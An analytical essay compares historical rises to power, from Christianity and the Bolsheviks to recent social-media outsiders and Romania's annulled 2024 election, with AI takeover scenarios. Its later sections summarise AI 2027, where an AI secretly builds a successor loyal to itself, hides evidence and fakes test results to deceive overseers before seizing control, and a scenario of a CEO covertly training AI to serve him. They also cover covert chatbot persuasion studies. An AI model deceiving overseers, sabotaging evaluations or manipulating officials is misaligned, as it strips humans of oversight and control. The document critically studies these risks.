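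If great skill makes success ten times as likely, the chance is still only one in 1,000. To reach even odds, skill would have to multiply the original chance by 5,000. Tenfold may be too low, because skill can help at every stage. Tripling the chance at each of the three stages would multiply the total by 27, to about one in 370. A good organizer can plausibly triple the chance at each early stage, but success at the last stage often depends on what the army does or whether a crisis comes.

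### Could someone back many candidates?

If 1,000 independent attempts each had a one-in-1,000 chance of success, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one would succeed, though real attempts are rarely independent.

The attempts may all depend on the same crisis. Suppose each still has an average chance of one in 1,000 but can succeed only in a crisis, which has a 20 percent chance of occurring. Each attempt then has a one-in-200 chance if the crisis comes, and at least one of 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed. The overall chance of a success is therefore about 20 percent, and thousands more attempts would hardly raise it. Spreading the 1,000 attempts evenly over five countries with unrelated crises would raise it to about 49 percent, but wars and depressions often hit many countries together.

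Candidates in the same country also compete for followers, money and eventually a single office. A backer who doesn't care which of them wins loses less from this competition, but still loses something if they split the same supporters or fight each other.

A failed attempt can also make the next one harder. After Münster, rulers across the region hunted down Anabaptists, including peaceful ones. After the Tokyo attack, Japan tightened its laws and put Aum under long-term surveillance. A failure can even help the other side. After troops crushed the Munich soviet, the army arranged anti-Bolshevik lectures for its soldiers and hired Hitler as one of the speakers. Backing many candidates also raises the risk of exposure. If each of 1,000 candidates has a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing the backer, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will.

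The Comintern, which supported Communist parties in more than fifty countries, is the nearest historical example of one backer with many candidates. Before the Second World War, Mongolia and its small neighbor Tuva were the only countries outside the Soviet Union that one of these parties fully controlled for more than a few months, and both parties had needed the Red Army's help. Between 1944 and 1949, Communists won power largely through their own armies in Yugoslavia, Albania and China, where foreign invasions had broken or badly weakened the old governments. These three successes came close together because they all depended on the Second World War.

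The Comintern's parties also shared its mistakes. From 1928 the Comintern told them to treat Social Democrats as their main enemy, whatever the situation in their own countries. The German Communists followed this policy while the Nazis' share of the vote grew from 2.6 to 37.3 percent.

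## Do outsiders rise faster in the age of social media?

Savonarola reached people from a pulpit, and the Nazis reached them through thousands of rallies and marches. A politician with a phone can now reach millions of people in a day at almost no cost. If most small groups failed because they were obscure, outsiders should now succeed faster and more often. Several politicians have won national office since 2009 with new or minor parties, but almost all of them already had fame, office, wealth or another party's voters when they began.

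### What the fast risers started with

| Leader or party | Assets at the start | Main channels | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Star Movement, Italy | A comedian's fame | Blog, local Meetup groups | 8 years from the start of the blog | 25.5% in 2013, in government from 2018 |
| Emmanuel Macron, France | Office (economy minister) | Television, press, canvassing | 13 months from the party's founding | President, 2017 |
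| Brexit Party, Britain | Fame and another party's voters | Rallies, Facebook | 6 weeks from its launch | 30.5% in the 2019 European election, no seats in Parliament that December |
| Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine | Fame (television star) | Television, Instagram | Under 4 months from his candidacy | President, 2019 |
| Nayib Bukele, El Salvador | Office (mayor of the capital) and family wealth | Facebook, Twitter | 16 months from his party's founding | President, 2019 |
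| Javier Milei, Argentina | Fame (television commentator) | Television, YouTube, TikTok | 28 months from his coalition's launch | President, 2023 |
| Călin Georgescu, Romania | About 5% in the polls | TikTok, Telegram | A few weeks of campaigning | Led the first round in 2024, but a court annulled the election |
| Péter Magyar, Hungary | Contacts inside the ruling party | YouTube, Facebook, rallies | 26 months from his first big interview | Prime minister, 2026 |
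| Balendra Shah, Nepal | Fame (rapper), office (mayor of Kathmandu) and an existing party | Social media, rallies | 6 months from the 2025 protests | Prime minister, 2026 |

The shortest rise times are the most misleading because they leave out fame or support gained earlier. Since 2015, Zelensky had starred in a popular television series as a teacher who becomes president, and his party took its name from the show. Nigel Farage launched the Brexit Party in April 2019, but his former party, UKIP, had won the previous European election with about 27 percent of the vote. In 2019 UKIP fell to about 3 percent, so Farage had largely moved his old voters to a new party.

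Magyar had less to start with. Few Hungarians knew him in early 2024, though he had held posts at state companies and had been married to the justice minister. That February Hungary's president resigned for pardoning a man who had helped cover up child abuse. Magyar went on a YouTube channel and accused the government of corruption. Four months later Tisza, a tiny party he had taken over, won about 30 percent of the vote in the European election, partly because voters left the older opposition parties for it. He then toured the country, and his supporters set up local groups called "Tisza islands". In April 2026 Tisza won a two-thirds majority in parliament and ended Viktor Orbán's sixteen years in power.

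Sudden rises also happened before social media. Silvio Berlusconi won the Italian election of March 1994 about two months after announcing he was entering politics, though he owned the country's main private television channels. Alberto Fujimori, a former university rector in Peru, was polling at only a few percent about a month before the first round of the 1990 presidential election. He got 29 percent in that round and won the June runoff. Peru had hyperinflation and a guerrilla war, and voters had lost patience with the established parties. Nine recent successes can't show that such rises are now more common, since nobody has counted the candidates who posted videos and failed.

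### What the internet added

Better evidence comes from studies that compare places that got the internet early with places that got it late. Italy's Five Star Movement suits such a study because it developed online. The comedian Beppe Grillo started a blog in January 2005, and his supporters used Meetup.com to organize local groups.

*Politics 2.0* (Campante, Durante and Sobbrio, 2013) compares how voting changed after 2001 in Italian towns near a major telephone exchange and in towns farther away. Bringing broadband to a town cost more the farther it was from an exchange, and engineers had placed the exchanges decades before the internet existed.

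At first broadband hurt outsiders. When coverage rose from zero to at least half of a town's households, turnout in the 2006 and 2008 elections fell by roughly 2 to 3.5 percentage points, and the parties outside the two main coalitions lost the most. In 2013, with Five Star on the ballot, the same increase in coverage added just under 4 points to the party's share of eligible voters. Its average share was 17 percent, so broadband explains less than a quarter of its support. The 4-point estimate is imprecise because by then distance from an exchange affected coverage much less.

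Broadband may have mattered more by making campaigns cheap. Five Star reportedly spent about €350,000 on the 2013 election, while the main center-left party had a budget of more than €10 million and got slightly fewer votes for the lower house. But low costs help every newcomer. Fare per Fermare il Declino, a new party that grew out of a blog by academic economists, also did better where broadband had spread, yet it won only about 0.7 percent of the vote. It had no celebrity like Grillo, though a scandal about its leader's qualifications also hurt it just before the election.

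Mobile internet seems to have lowered approval of governments in many countries. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) used surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017, and compared changes in opinion between regions as 3G mobile networks spread. Approval of the government fell where coverage grew, but only in countries that did not censor the internet. In the few countries with the least corruption, approval rose. People with 3G coverage also reacted more strongly to real corruption scandals.

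In Europe, Guriev and colleagues found that as 3G spread, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them, while other opposition parties gained none. Outsiders with a populist message therefore benefited from discontent that mobile internet had helped to spread, somewhat as the Nazis had benefited from the depression.

Social networks also make it easier for people to act together. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) studies the Russian network VK during the protests against election fraud in December 2011. VK spread first among students at its founder's university in St. Petersburg, and then to their hometowns. Some cities happened to send more students there in the founder's years than in the years just before or after, and the paper uses those differences to separate VK's effect from other features of each city.

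A 10 percent increase in VK users raised the chance of a protest in a city by 4.6 percent and the number of protesters by 19 percent. VK appears to have helped people who were already angry to coordinate. It did not turn people against the government, which was if anything more popular where the network had spread further. The protests did not stop Vladimir Putin from returning to the presidency in 2012.

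### Crowds without organization

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci explains in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) why online movements often gather huge crowds and then lose. Organizers spent about six months preparing the 1963 March on Washington, arranging everything from buses to the sound system. This tedious work taught them to trust each other, settle arguments and make decisions together. A large march was therefore a warning to the government that a capable organization was behind it.

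A movement can now skip that work and fill a square within days. Tufekci argues that it then has no accepted way to choose representatives, negotiate or change its methods, and she calls this inability to change course a "tactical freeze". When the government offered talks to the protesters occupying Istanbul's Gezi Park in 2013, they had trouble deciding who could speak for them. The problem is older than the internet. In January 1919, a huge crowd in Berlin went home because it had no instructions. But online tools let more movements reach that point unprepared.

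Nepal seems at first to contradict this argument. On September 4, 2025, the government blocked 26 social media platforms. Four days later, young people already angry about corruption and politicians' wealthy children marched on parliament. Police killed 19 protesters that day. The next day crowds burned the parliament building and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. More than 100,000 people joined a server on the chat platform Discord, where participants debated who should lead the country and voted for Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. She became interim prime minister on September 12.

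But the protesters had not taken control of the state. The army restored order and talked with their representatives, and the president made the appointment. The protesters also had no party of their own ready for the election in March 2026. Shah, the mayor of Kathmandu, ran for prime minister with the Rastriya Swatantra Party, which a television host had founded in 2022 and which already had seats in parliament. The party won a large majority. This fits Tufekci's argument fairly well, because a crowd brought down the government in two days but politicians with an existing organization won power afterward. However, the protesters got much of what they wanted, so a movement can achieve some of its aims without being able to govern.

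Grillo's supporters did much more of the slow work that Tufekci considers important. They met in person, ran candidates in 17 towns in 2008 and 103 in 2012, and won their first mayor's office in 2010, according to Campante and colleagues. They entered a national election only after that. Online tools can therefore help build an organization as well as gather a crowd, but in this case building one took years. The organization didn't guarantee lasting success. Five Star won almost a third of the vote in 2018 and governed first with the far right and then with the center left, but its share of the vote had fallen to about 15 percent by 2022.

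### Călin Georgescu and the annulled election

Georgescu came closest to rising from nothing. He was a nationalist who sympathized with Russia and ran for president of Romania without a party. OSW (2024), a Polish research institute, puts his average support in the polls at 5 percent. On November 24, 2024, he came first among more than a dozen candidates, with 22.94 percent of the vote, or over two million votes. He wasn't completely new to politics, since the far-right party AUR had once proposed him as prime minister. The polls may also have missed some of his support, in which case his rise was less sudden than it looked.

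Outside researchers documented part of his online promotion. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) describes a network of Telegram channels that helped him reach 1.4 billion total views on TikTok. That is more than seventy views per inhabitant of Romania, so the total is a poor guide to how many voters he reached. His official TikTok account gained about 289,000 followers, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Manufactured Support*. VIGINUM (2025), the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, concluded that someone had run a sophisticated campaign to manipulate TikTok's algorithm. TikTok announced that it had removed a network of 78 accounts promoting him. Those accounts had only 1,781 followers and operated mainly from Romania, according to EDMO, a European group that studies disinformation.

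The larger claims come from Romanian intelligence files, which describe more than 25,000 TikTok accounts and $381,000 in payments, according to the investigative news site VSquare. Officials also suspected Russia, but the files did not prove who had directed the campaign. The National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, may have paid for part of it. The Romanian news site Snoop reported in December 2024 that tax officials had traced the money for one influencer campaign to the party. The influencers described an ideal president without naming anyone, and comments under the videos promoted Georgescu. The party denied meaning to help him.

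Nobody has established how many votes any of this won. VSquare notes that neither the intelligence files nor the court that annulled the election addressed the question, and finds no strong case that social media alone put Georgescu first. If the files are right, he had substantial hidden backing, so he did not start with minimal resources. He is the best recent example of a little-known person winning millions of votes mainly by persuasion only if the files are exaggerated.

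The Romanian state reacted within two weeks. The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) sets out the sequence:

- **November 28.** The national defense council announced that it had evidence of cyberattacks and that TikTok had given one candidate preferential treatment.
- **December 2.** The Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result after a recount.
- **December 4.** President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence files.
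- **December 6.** The Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the entire election, two days before the runoff.

The judges objected to unlabeled campaign videos, the manipulation of social media algorithms and the hidden use of digital technology, including AI. They also pointed out that Georgescu had declared zero campaign spending, which Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process*, says contradicted the intelligence files. They held that the violations had made the whole process unfair, so they did not need to show that he would have lost in a fair campaign.

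Elena Lasconi, the liberal who was due to face Georgescu in the runoff, accused the judges of "trampling on democracy". Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called the decision "extreme and deeply concerning" and noted that the court had reversed itself within four days. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's complaint without judging the evidence against him, because it held that the right to free elections in the European human rights convention covers legislatures, not a president with powers as limited as Romania's.

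Election officials barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun. Many of his voters turned to George Simion, the leader of AUR, an established party. Simion won 41 percent in the first round but lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest. The annulment had stopped Georgescu without removing the discontent he had used. Democracy Reporting International found 323 TikTok accounts impersonating candidates or parties in the five weeks before the rerun.

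In September 2026, Georgescu went on trial with Horațiu Potra, a mercenary leader, and 20 others. Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026) reports that prosecutors claim the two men discussed using people with military training to make protests against the annulment violent. Georgescu denies wrongdoing. Marin's *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal* (2026) reports that prosecutors have also opened an investigation into the annulment after 600 complaints.

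In November 2026 President Dan said that the court had annulled the election because of undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence. ACTMedia's *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference* (2026) reports that he added that day that Russia might still have tried to manipulate the vote. In December he said that a forthcoming report would describe Georgescu's connections with Russia. Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărțit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) noted that two years after the annulment, Romanians still had no full official account of who had intervened, how, and on what scale.

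## How long did rises to power take, and how do AI takeover scenarios compare?

Georgescu rose within weeks but never took office. The movements that did end up ruling took much longer, and they grew unevenly.

| Movement | Founding date and size | First control of territory or office | Control of a state | Years from founding to state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | About 30, perhaps 20 people | 312, Constantine's support | 380, official religion | About 350 |
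| Islam | About 610, Muhammad and a few relatives and friends | 622, Medina | 630, Mecca | About 20 |
| Taiping | 1843, Hong and a few converts | 1851, the town of Yongan | 1853, Nanjing | 10 |
| Bolsheviks | 1903, a faction of a party with 360 members in the capital | September 1917, Petrograd Soviet | October 1917 | 14 |
| Nazis | January 1919, a few dozen members | January 1930, a ministry in the state of Thuringia | January 1933 | 14 |
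| Chinese Communists | July 1921, 50 to 57 members | Late 1927, bases in the hills | October 1949 | 28 |

The last column depends on what counts as a state. If Medina counts, Muhammad needed about twelve years. The Bolsheviks didn't win their civil war until early 1921, and the Taiping never ruled most of China. None of the six took less than ten years on any of these definitions. The table covers only successes, so it can't show how long an average group would take.

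### How fast did they grow?

If a movement grows from *A* members to *B*, it has doubled log₂(*B*/*A*) times. Dividing the time this growth took by the number of doublings gives the doubling time.

| What grew | Growth | Doublings | Time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians, at Stark's rate | 40% a decade | log₂ 1.4 = 0.49 | 10 years | 21 years |
| Nazi votes, May 1928 to July 1932 | 0.81 million to 13.7 million | log₂ 17 = 4.1 | 50 months | 12 months |
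| Chinese Communists, 1937 to 1940 | 40,000 to 800,000 | log₂ 20 = 4.3 | 36 months | 8 months |
| Chinese Communists, January 1925 to April 1927 | 1,000 to 57,000 | log₂ 57 = 5.8 | 27 months | 5 months |
| Bolsheviks, February to October 1917 | 24,000 to 400,000 | log₂ 16.7 = 4.1 | 8 months | 2 months |

The Bolshevik figure uses the party's own count for October. Using the later Soviet estimates for January and October instead gives about 2.3 months, and using the lowest estimate for early 1918 gives between five and six months.

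These are the movements' best years, and a different starting date can change the result a lot. In May 1924 a joint list of Nazis and other far-right nationalists won about 1.9 million votes. Measured from that election, the vote took almost three years to double on average. Within the period in the table, the Nazi vote doubled about every 9 months between the 1928 and 1930 elections, then about every 20 months until July 1932, and then it fell.

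Nazi membership grew more steadily. It doubled about every 18 months from the end of 1925 to the end of 1928, while the party was doing badly in elections, and about every 13 months over the next two years. The depression therefore sped up recruitment somewhat but changed the party's election results far more.

Christianity, by contrast, grew fastest when it was tiny. Ehrman's rates imply that the number of Christians doubled every 5 years until AD 60, every 15 years until 100, every 24 years until 300 and every 30 years after that. On the curve Lucero fitted to Ehrman's estimates, the doubling time rises from 3 years in the first decade to 36 in the last. No plausible estimate of Christian numbers implies growth close to that of 1917.

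### What set the pace?

The two Communist parties had long periods of obscurity or defeat, then grew very fast once a war gave them an opening. The Bolsheviks took fourteen years to reach about 24,000 members, then grew sixteenfold in eight months. The Chinese party was still confined to a poor corner of the northwest after fifteen years. The Nazis similarly spent eleven years on the fringe before their vote rose sharply in September 1930.

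Slow travel and printing don't explain why these rises took so long. The Bolsheviks grew quickly in 1917 through newspapers, trains and conversations in factories and barracks, most of which they already had before the war. Luther's printers could put a new pamphlet on sale within two days, yet Konstanz took ten years from the Ninety-Five Theses to adopt the Reformation.

Winning people's trust took longer than reaching them. At 40 percent growth a decade, or 3.4 percent a year, a congregation of about 30 Christians gained one member a year beyond replacing those who died. Hong's friend Feng Yunshan lived and worked among the villagers of Guangxi for about three years before the Taiping had 2,000 followers there. The Bolsheviks could move faster in 1917 because they mostly offered people things they already wanted.

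Election dates mattered for parties that sought office legally. Magyar's party won about 30 percent of the Hungarian vote in June 2024 but had to wait 22 months for a national election. The Nazis were luckier because Brüning dissolved the 1928 parliament two years early, in 1930, just as the depression was turning voters against the established parties.

The Bolsheviks spent nearly all of their rise waiting for a crisis. Even if a far better organizer had cut their eight months of growth in 1917 to a week, their rise would still have taken more than thirteen years.

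Fast growth could also give a movement a chance in crises that would end before a slower one was ready. At the start of 1905, the whole Social Democratic party had fewer than 300 members in St. Petersburg. At the pace of 1917, doubling every two months, it would have had about 19,000 a year later (300 × 2⁶ = 19,200). Even that might not have been enough, because most of the tsar's troops stayed loyal that year.

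### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might take over. Two contributors had earlier used history to argue that a takeover was possible, Kokotajlo in the essay on Cortés and Scott Alexander in the FAQ that cited Hitler.

The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do most of its research. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned. It doesn't try to escape, but sets out to design a successor, Agent-5, that will serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. Researchers notice warning signs, and someone leaks them to the press. A committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the ending that Kokotajlo and colleagues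 thought more likely, and 6–4 to slow down in the other, where humans stay in charge.

Persuasion becomes important in November 2027, when the company starts using Agent-5. The system has read the company's messages and can predict what would alarm or reassure the committee, so it hides alarming evidence and produces reassuring evidence. By December, cabinet officials, generals and leading members of Congress are consulting it, many of them for hours a day, and it has begun trading favors among them. AI 2027 describes December as probably the last month in which humans could have kept control, three or four months after Agent-4 appeared.

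In *AI 2027*, the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. Until then it still depends on people, so it directs the building of factories and robots. *Introducing AI 2027*, a companion post, gives the same reason for the delay. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team had not thought much about the exact timing, so the delay of two and a half years is a rough guess at how long it takes to build an economy that can run without humans.

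According to an appendix, the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is believable for the lobbying, since Agent-5 gives useful advice to officials who already want to trust it. But the plot also depends on Agent-5 faking the test results that would have exposed it, which no ordinary lobbyist could do.

Forecasts of when such systems might exist have shifted both later and earlier. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially.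 It gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The forecasters calculated that this speedup is five months ahead of the scenario.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. The post distinguishes several dates that people often confuse, including when AI gains a capability, when humans can no longer change the outcome, and when AIs are visibly in charge. The November forecasts are about capability, so they make an early start to the story more likely but are not evidence that officials would hand over control within a few months.

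### A chief executive as the proxy

Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) uses the dates of *AI 2027* and its company, OpenBrain, but makes the AI loyal to the company's chief executive. In July 2027 he fears that the government will push him aside. In August, after a few compliant employees give an AI the access it needs, he has it secretly train the company's future systems to serve him. The company's AI then helps persuade the government to merge all American AI projects into his.

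During 2028 the AI writes the chief executive's speeches, advises him on his appearance and tells him what to post. It also promotes favorable stories about him on social media and quietly undermines his rivals. A politician close to him wins the presidential election that November and makes him a special adviser. The chief executive then replaces the other advisers with his own people until the president has no real power. The election comes sixteen months after the first plan. The AI aims much of its later persuasion at voters, so it still has to wait for the election.

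Members of the AI Futures Project, which published both scenarios, put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming AI itself doesn't take over. In this scenario, a human seizes power with an obedient AI. But Kastner points out that it would look the same from outside if the AI were using the chief executive and planned to turn on him later, in which case he would be a human proxy without knowing it.

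### Where the clock starts

Both scenarios begin inside a leading AI company with huge computing power and direct access to the government. In a comment on the scenario, Kastner stressed that the chief executive starts with power and prestige and is "not some random guy". Lifland similarly told AXRP that the AI stays inside the company because an escaped AI would find few powerful chips that nobody was watching, while one that stayed could gain influence over the company and then the government.

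Comparing the few months in *AI 2027* with the Bolsheviks' fourteen years is therefore misleading. Counting from the founding of the AI's company would add about twelve years, judging by OpenAI, a real company in a similar position that was founded in 2015. People did most of the work in those years, and the AI starts with what they built.

A fairer comparison is with the last stage of Hitler's rise, when he already had a mass party and was bargaining with people in office. He met Papen on January 4, 1933, and became chancellor 26 days later. Parliament passed the Enabling Act 52 days after that. A few officials can give away control of a state in under three months, especially if a rival worries them more. Papen wanted to beat Schleicher, and the committee in *AI 2027* wants to beat China. But by the time of the Enabling Act Hitler also had the police and the storm troopers, whereas Agent-5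 has to rely at first on advice and deception.

### Which limits could an AI relax?

An AI could avoid several limits that slowed human organizers. Feng could live in only one village at a time, but an AI can hold a very large number of conversations at once and never has to stop. The Chinese Communists spent much of the early 1940s training new members, whereas an AI could copy a trained organizer. In *AI 2027*, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share a single memory, so a new copy starts with everything the others have learned.

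The people being persuaded don't speed up in the same way. A senator has only so many hours in a day, however many copies of an AI are available to talk to her. Religious converts often needed months or years to see how members behaved. An AI might shorten this by being useful, since people may come to rely on a good assistant before it asks them for anything. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* accepts that adults are hard to convert because they already have competing beliefs, and suggests that an AI could target children if necessary. Targeting children would mean waiting years for them to grow up.

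Laws and institutions also limit how fast someone can gain power. An AI can't bring forward a fixed presidential election by campaigning faster, although it might persuade a government to call an early one where the constitution allows it. Slow institutions can also help whoever is trying to get around them. In an interview that Qureshi published, the researcher Rose Hadshar argues that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed and may not carry over to AI speed. Romania's Constitutional Court took only twelve days to annul an election, but it was reacting to a public result, while the decisive steps in both AI scenarios happen in secret.

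If an AI needed an opening, as Lenin did, it would also have to wait for one. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* predicts plenty of openings, because AI could cause a crisis, for instance by putting large numbers of people out of work. If that happened soon, an AI might not have to wait long, whereas Lenin waited for most of his career. The AI would still have to be ready when the crisis came, and so would its human rivals, many of whom would have AI systems of their own.

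## Do the historical cases support claims about AI?

The movements in this history are evidence about AI only if an AI would resemble their founders in the ways that determined which movements succeeded. Writers who cite Hitler or Lenin usually focus on their skill. But an AI would also have a different starting position, reach people by different means and need different kinds of help. Some of these differences would help it gain power and others would hinder it.

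### Which past cases should count?

Estimating an AI's chances from history requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases that the new case belongs with. The choice can change the estimate by a factor of thousands.

| Reference class | How often they won | What an AI would need to have in common with them |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups that wanted power | Unknown, but probably very rarely | A start with few followers and no position |
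| Founders who won | Always, by definition | Whatever made them win |
| Coup plotters | About half the time | Allies inside the state, usually with soldiers |
| Small expeditions against empires | Unknown | Better weapons or methods than the defenders |

The argument from history mostly uses the founders who won, who can show how a rise happens but not how likely it was.

Suppose someone thinks an AI would have a one-in-10,000 chance of gaining great power if it resembles an ordinary small group, and an even chance if it resembles coup plotters. If they consider the two resemblances equally likely, their overall estimate is 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 25 percent. If they give the coup comparison a 10 percent chance of being the right one, the estimate is about 5 percent. Almost all of either figure comes from the coup comparison, so the disagreement is mainly about whether an AI would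 have the advantages coup plotters have.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. An AI that advised a government every day would have a plotter's access but would command no battalions. An AI that could only talk to members of the public would be closer to a small group with an unusually good speaker. Neither comparison is exact, because everyone in all four classes was human and faced human opponents who thought at the same speed.

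### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Kokotajlo wrote the 2020 essay on the conquerors to answer other AI researchers, including Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, who had claimed that an AI could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. They thought it would have to start out as strong as a major country, or grow much faster than the rest of the world for a while.

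The conquests are good evidence against using starting strength this way. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He got close to the emperor by promising peace, then captured him in an ambush and gave orders through him. Kokotajlo attributes such victories to somewhat better technology and "strategic and diplomatic cunning", which the Europeans had gained from experience. Pizarro had Cortés's example to follow, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century before Albuquerque. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then left. By analogy, an AI might need only a modest lead in cunning.

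Some military historians think the technological gap in the Americas was much larger than that. Steel, horses and disciplined infantry had developed over thousands of years in Europe and Asia, and the Aztecs and Incas faced them all at once. If the Spanish won mainly because of their weapons, the conquests are poor evidence about persuasion.

Matthew Barnett, one of the critics the essay credits, argued that smallpox mattered more than either weapons or cunning. Kokotajlo answered that even if nine-tenths of the defenders had died, the rest would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Barnett replied that a society with so many dead has also lost its chain of command. The timing supports Kokotajlo in the Aztec case, because Cortés had allied with the city of Tlaxcala and taken the emperor hostage before smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520. It supports Barnett in Peru, where the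 disease had probably killed an emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths led to the civil war he exploited.

Local allies complicate the comparison more than disease does. Nearly all the soldiers on Cortés's side in 1521 were Tlaxcalans and others who resented Aztec rule, so the war was as much their revolt as his conquest. Cortés had to win their cooperation, but they already resented the Aztecs before he arrived.

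Kokotajlo thinks these alliances suggest how an AI might win. Some humans with AI advisers could defeat other humans, and the advisers could end up as the real rulers. The Spaniards betrayed their allies in a similar way after the victory. But they also had their own weapons and a steady supply of new arrivals from Spain, which an AI that could only give advice would lack.

Kokotajlo denies having cherry-picked the conquerors, and reports predicting a third similar case from the first two, then finding Albuquerque in a search that same morning. This is a better test than most historical analogies get, but the search was for another success. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden in 1513. Writers on AI risk have since compiled longer lists of precedents, adding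 the Normans, the British East India Company and rabbits in Australia, but more successes don't improve the estimate of how often a small force wins.

### Does political talent have a ceiling?

Premise 2 of the argument is that advanced AI would match or exceed the founders in the skills that mattered. Skeptics reply that there may be little room to exceed them. A careful child can play tic-tac-toe about as well as anyone, while the best chess players beat nearly everyone. Chess players can keep improving because the rules are fixed and the results are clear. Politics is noisy, feedback is slow and opponents adapt, so extra intelligence may soon stop helping.

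The historical evidence for a low ceiling on what skill can achieve is that famous leaders usually rose to power once, in one country. If they had a general talent for gaining power, some of them should have done it again somewhere different. Che Guevara tried to after the Cuban revolution, but he failed and was killed in Bolivia. Sales may be similar, since beyond basic competence, a salesperson's results seem to depend mostly on finding the right customers and approaching many of them.

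The lack of repeat winners is weak evidence, though, because people who have won power in one country seldom have a reason to start again in another. Napoleon retook France in 1815 with almost no shots fired, but he was returning to an army that already knew him. The sales comparison could even favor an AI, since an AI can approach far more people than any salesperson, even if a low ceiling on persuasive skill limited how good each conversation could be.

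An AI could also tailor its words, talking to each person privately about what that person wants. A speaker has to say the same thing to a whole crowd, so anything that pleases one listener may annoy another. Tailoring is a plausible advantage, but studies of political messages tailored to individuals have mostly found modest effects.

A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggested that AI would surpass humans at mathematics long before it surpassed them at persuasion, because evolution had long rewarded skill at persuasion but hardly rewarded skill at mathematics. AI has become extremely good at mathematics, but it has also begun to outperform people at one kind of persuasion.

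### What the persuasion experiments found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the four experiments that Clark's newsletter described. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

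| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for a £1,000 prize. The coaching let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

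The AI's lead seems to come from volume. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

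This is strong evidence of an advantage in written argument. It is weaker evidence about the skills of leaders like Hitler or Lenin, who did not win followers by presenting facts quickly. But participants in the fourth experiment found the AI more empathetic than the canvassers, so it did more than give them a lot of information. That experiment gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7, though the canvassers' firm had spent years collecting money for the same charity.

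Most of the change in opinion didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A movement would have to keep talking to its supporters, which would be much easier for an AI than for a canvasser.

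All of these participants were taking part in a study and had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search and voice features and recruited registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

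- **Covert persuasion.** For eight weeks the chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- **Open persuasion.** The chatbot behaved normally for eight weeks, and then users had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.
- **No persuasion.** The chatbot behaved normally throughout.

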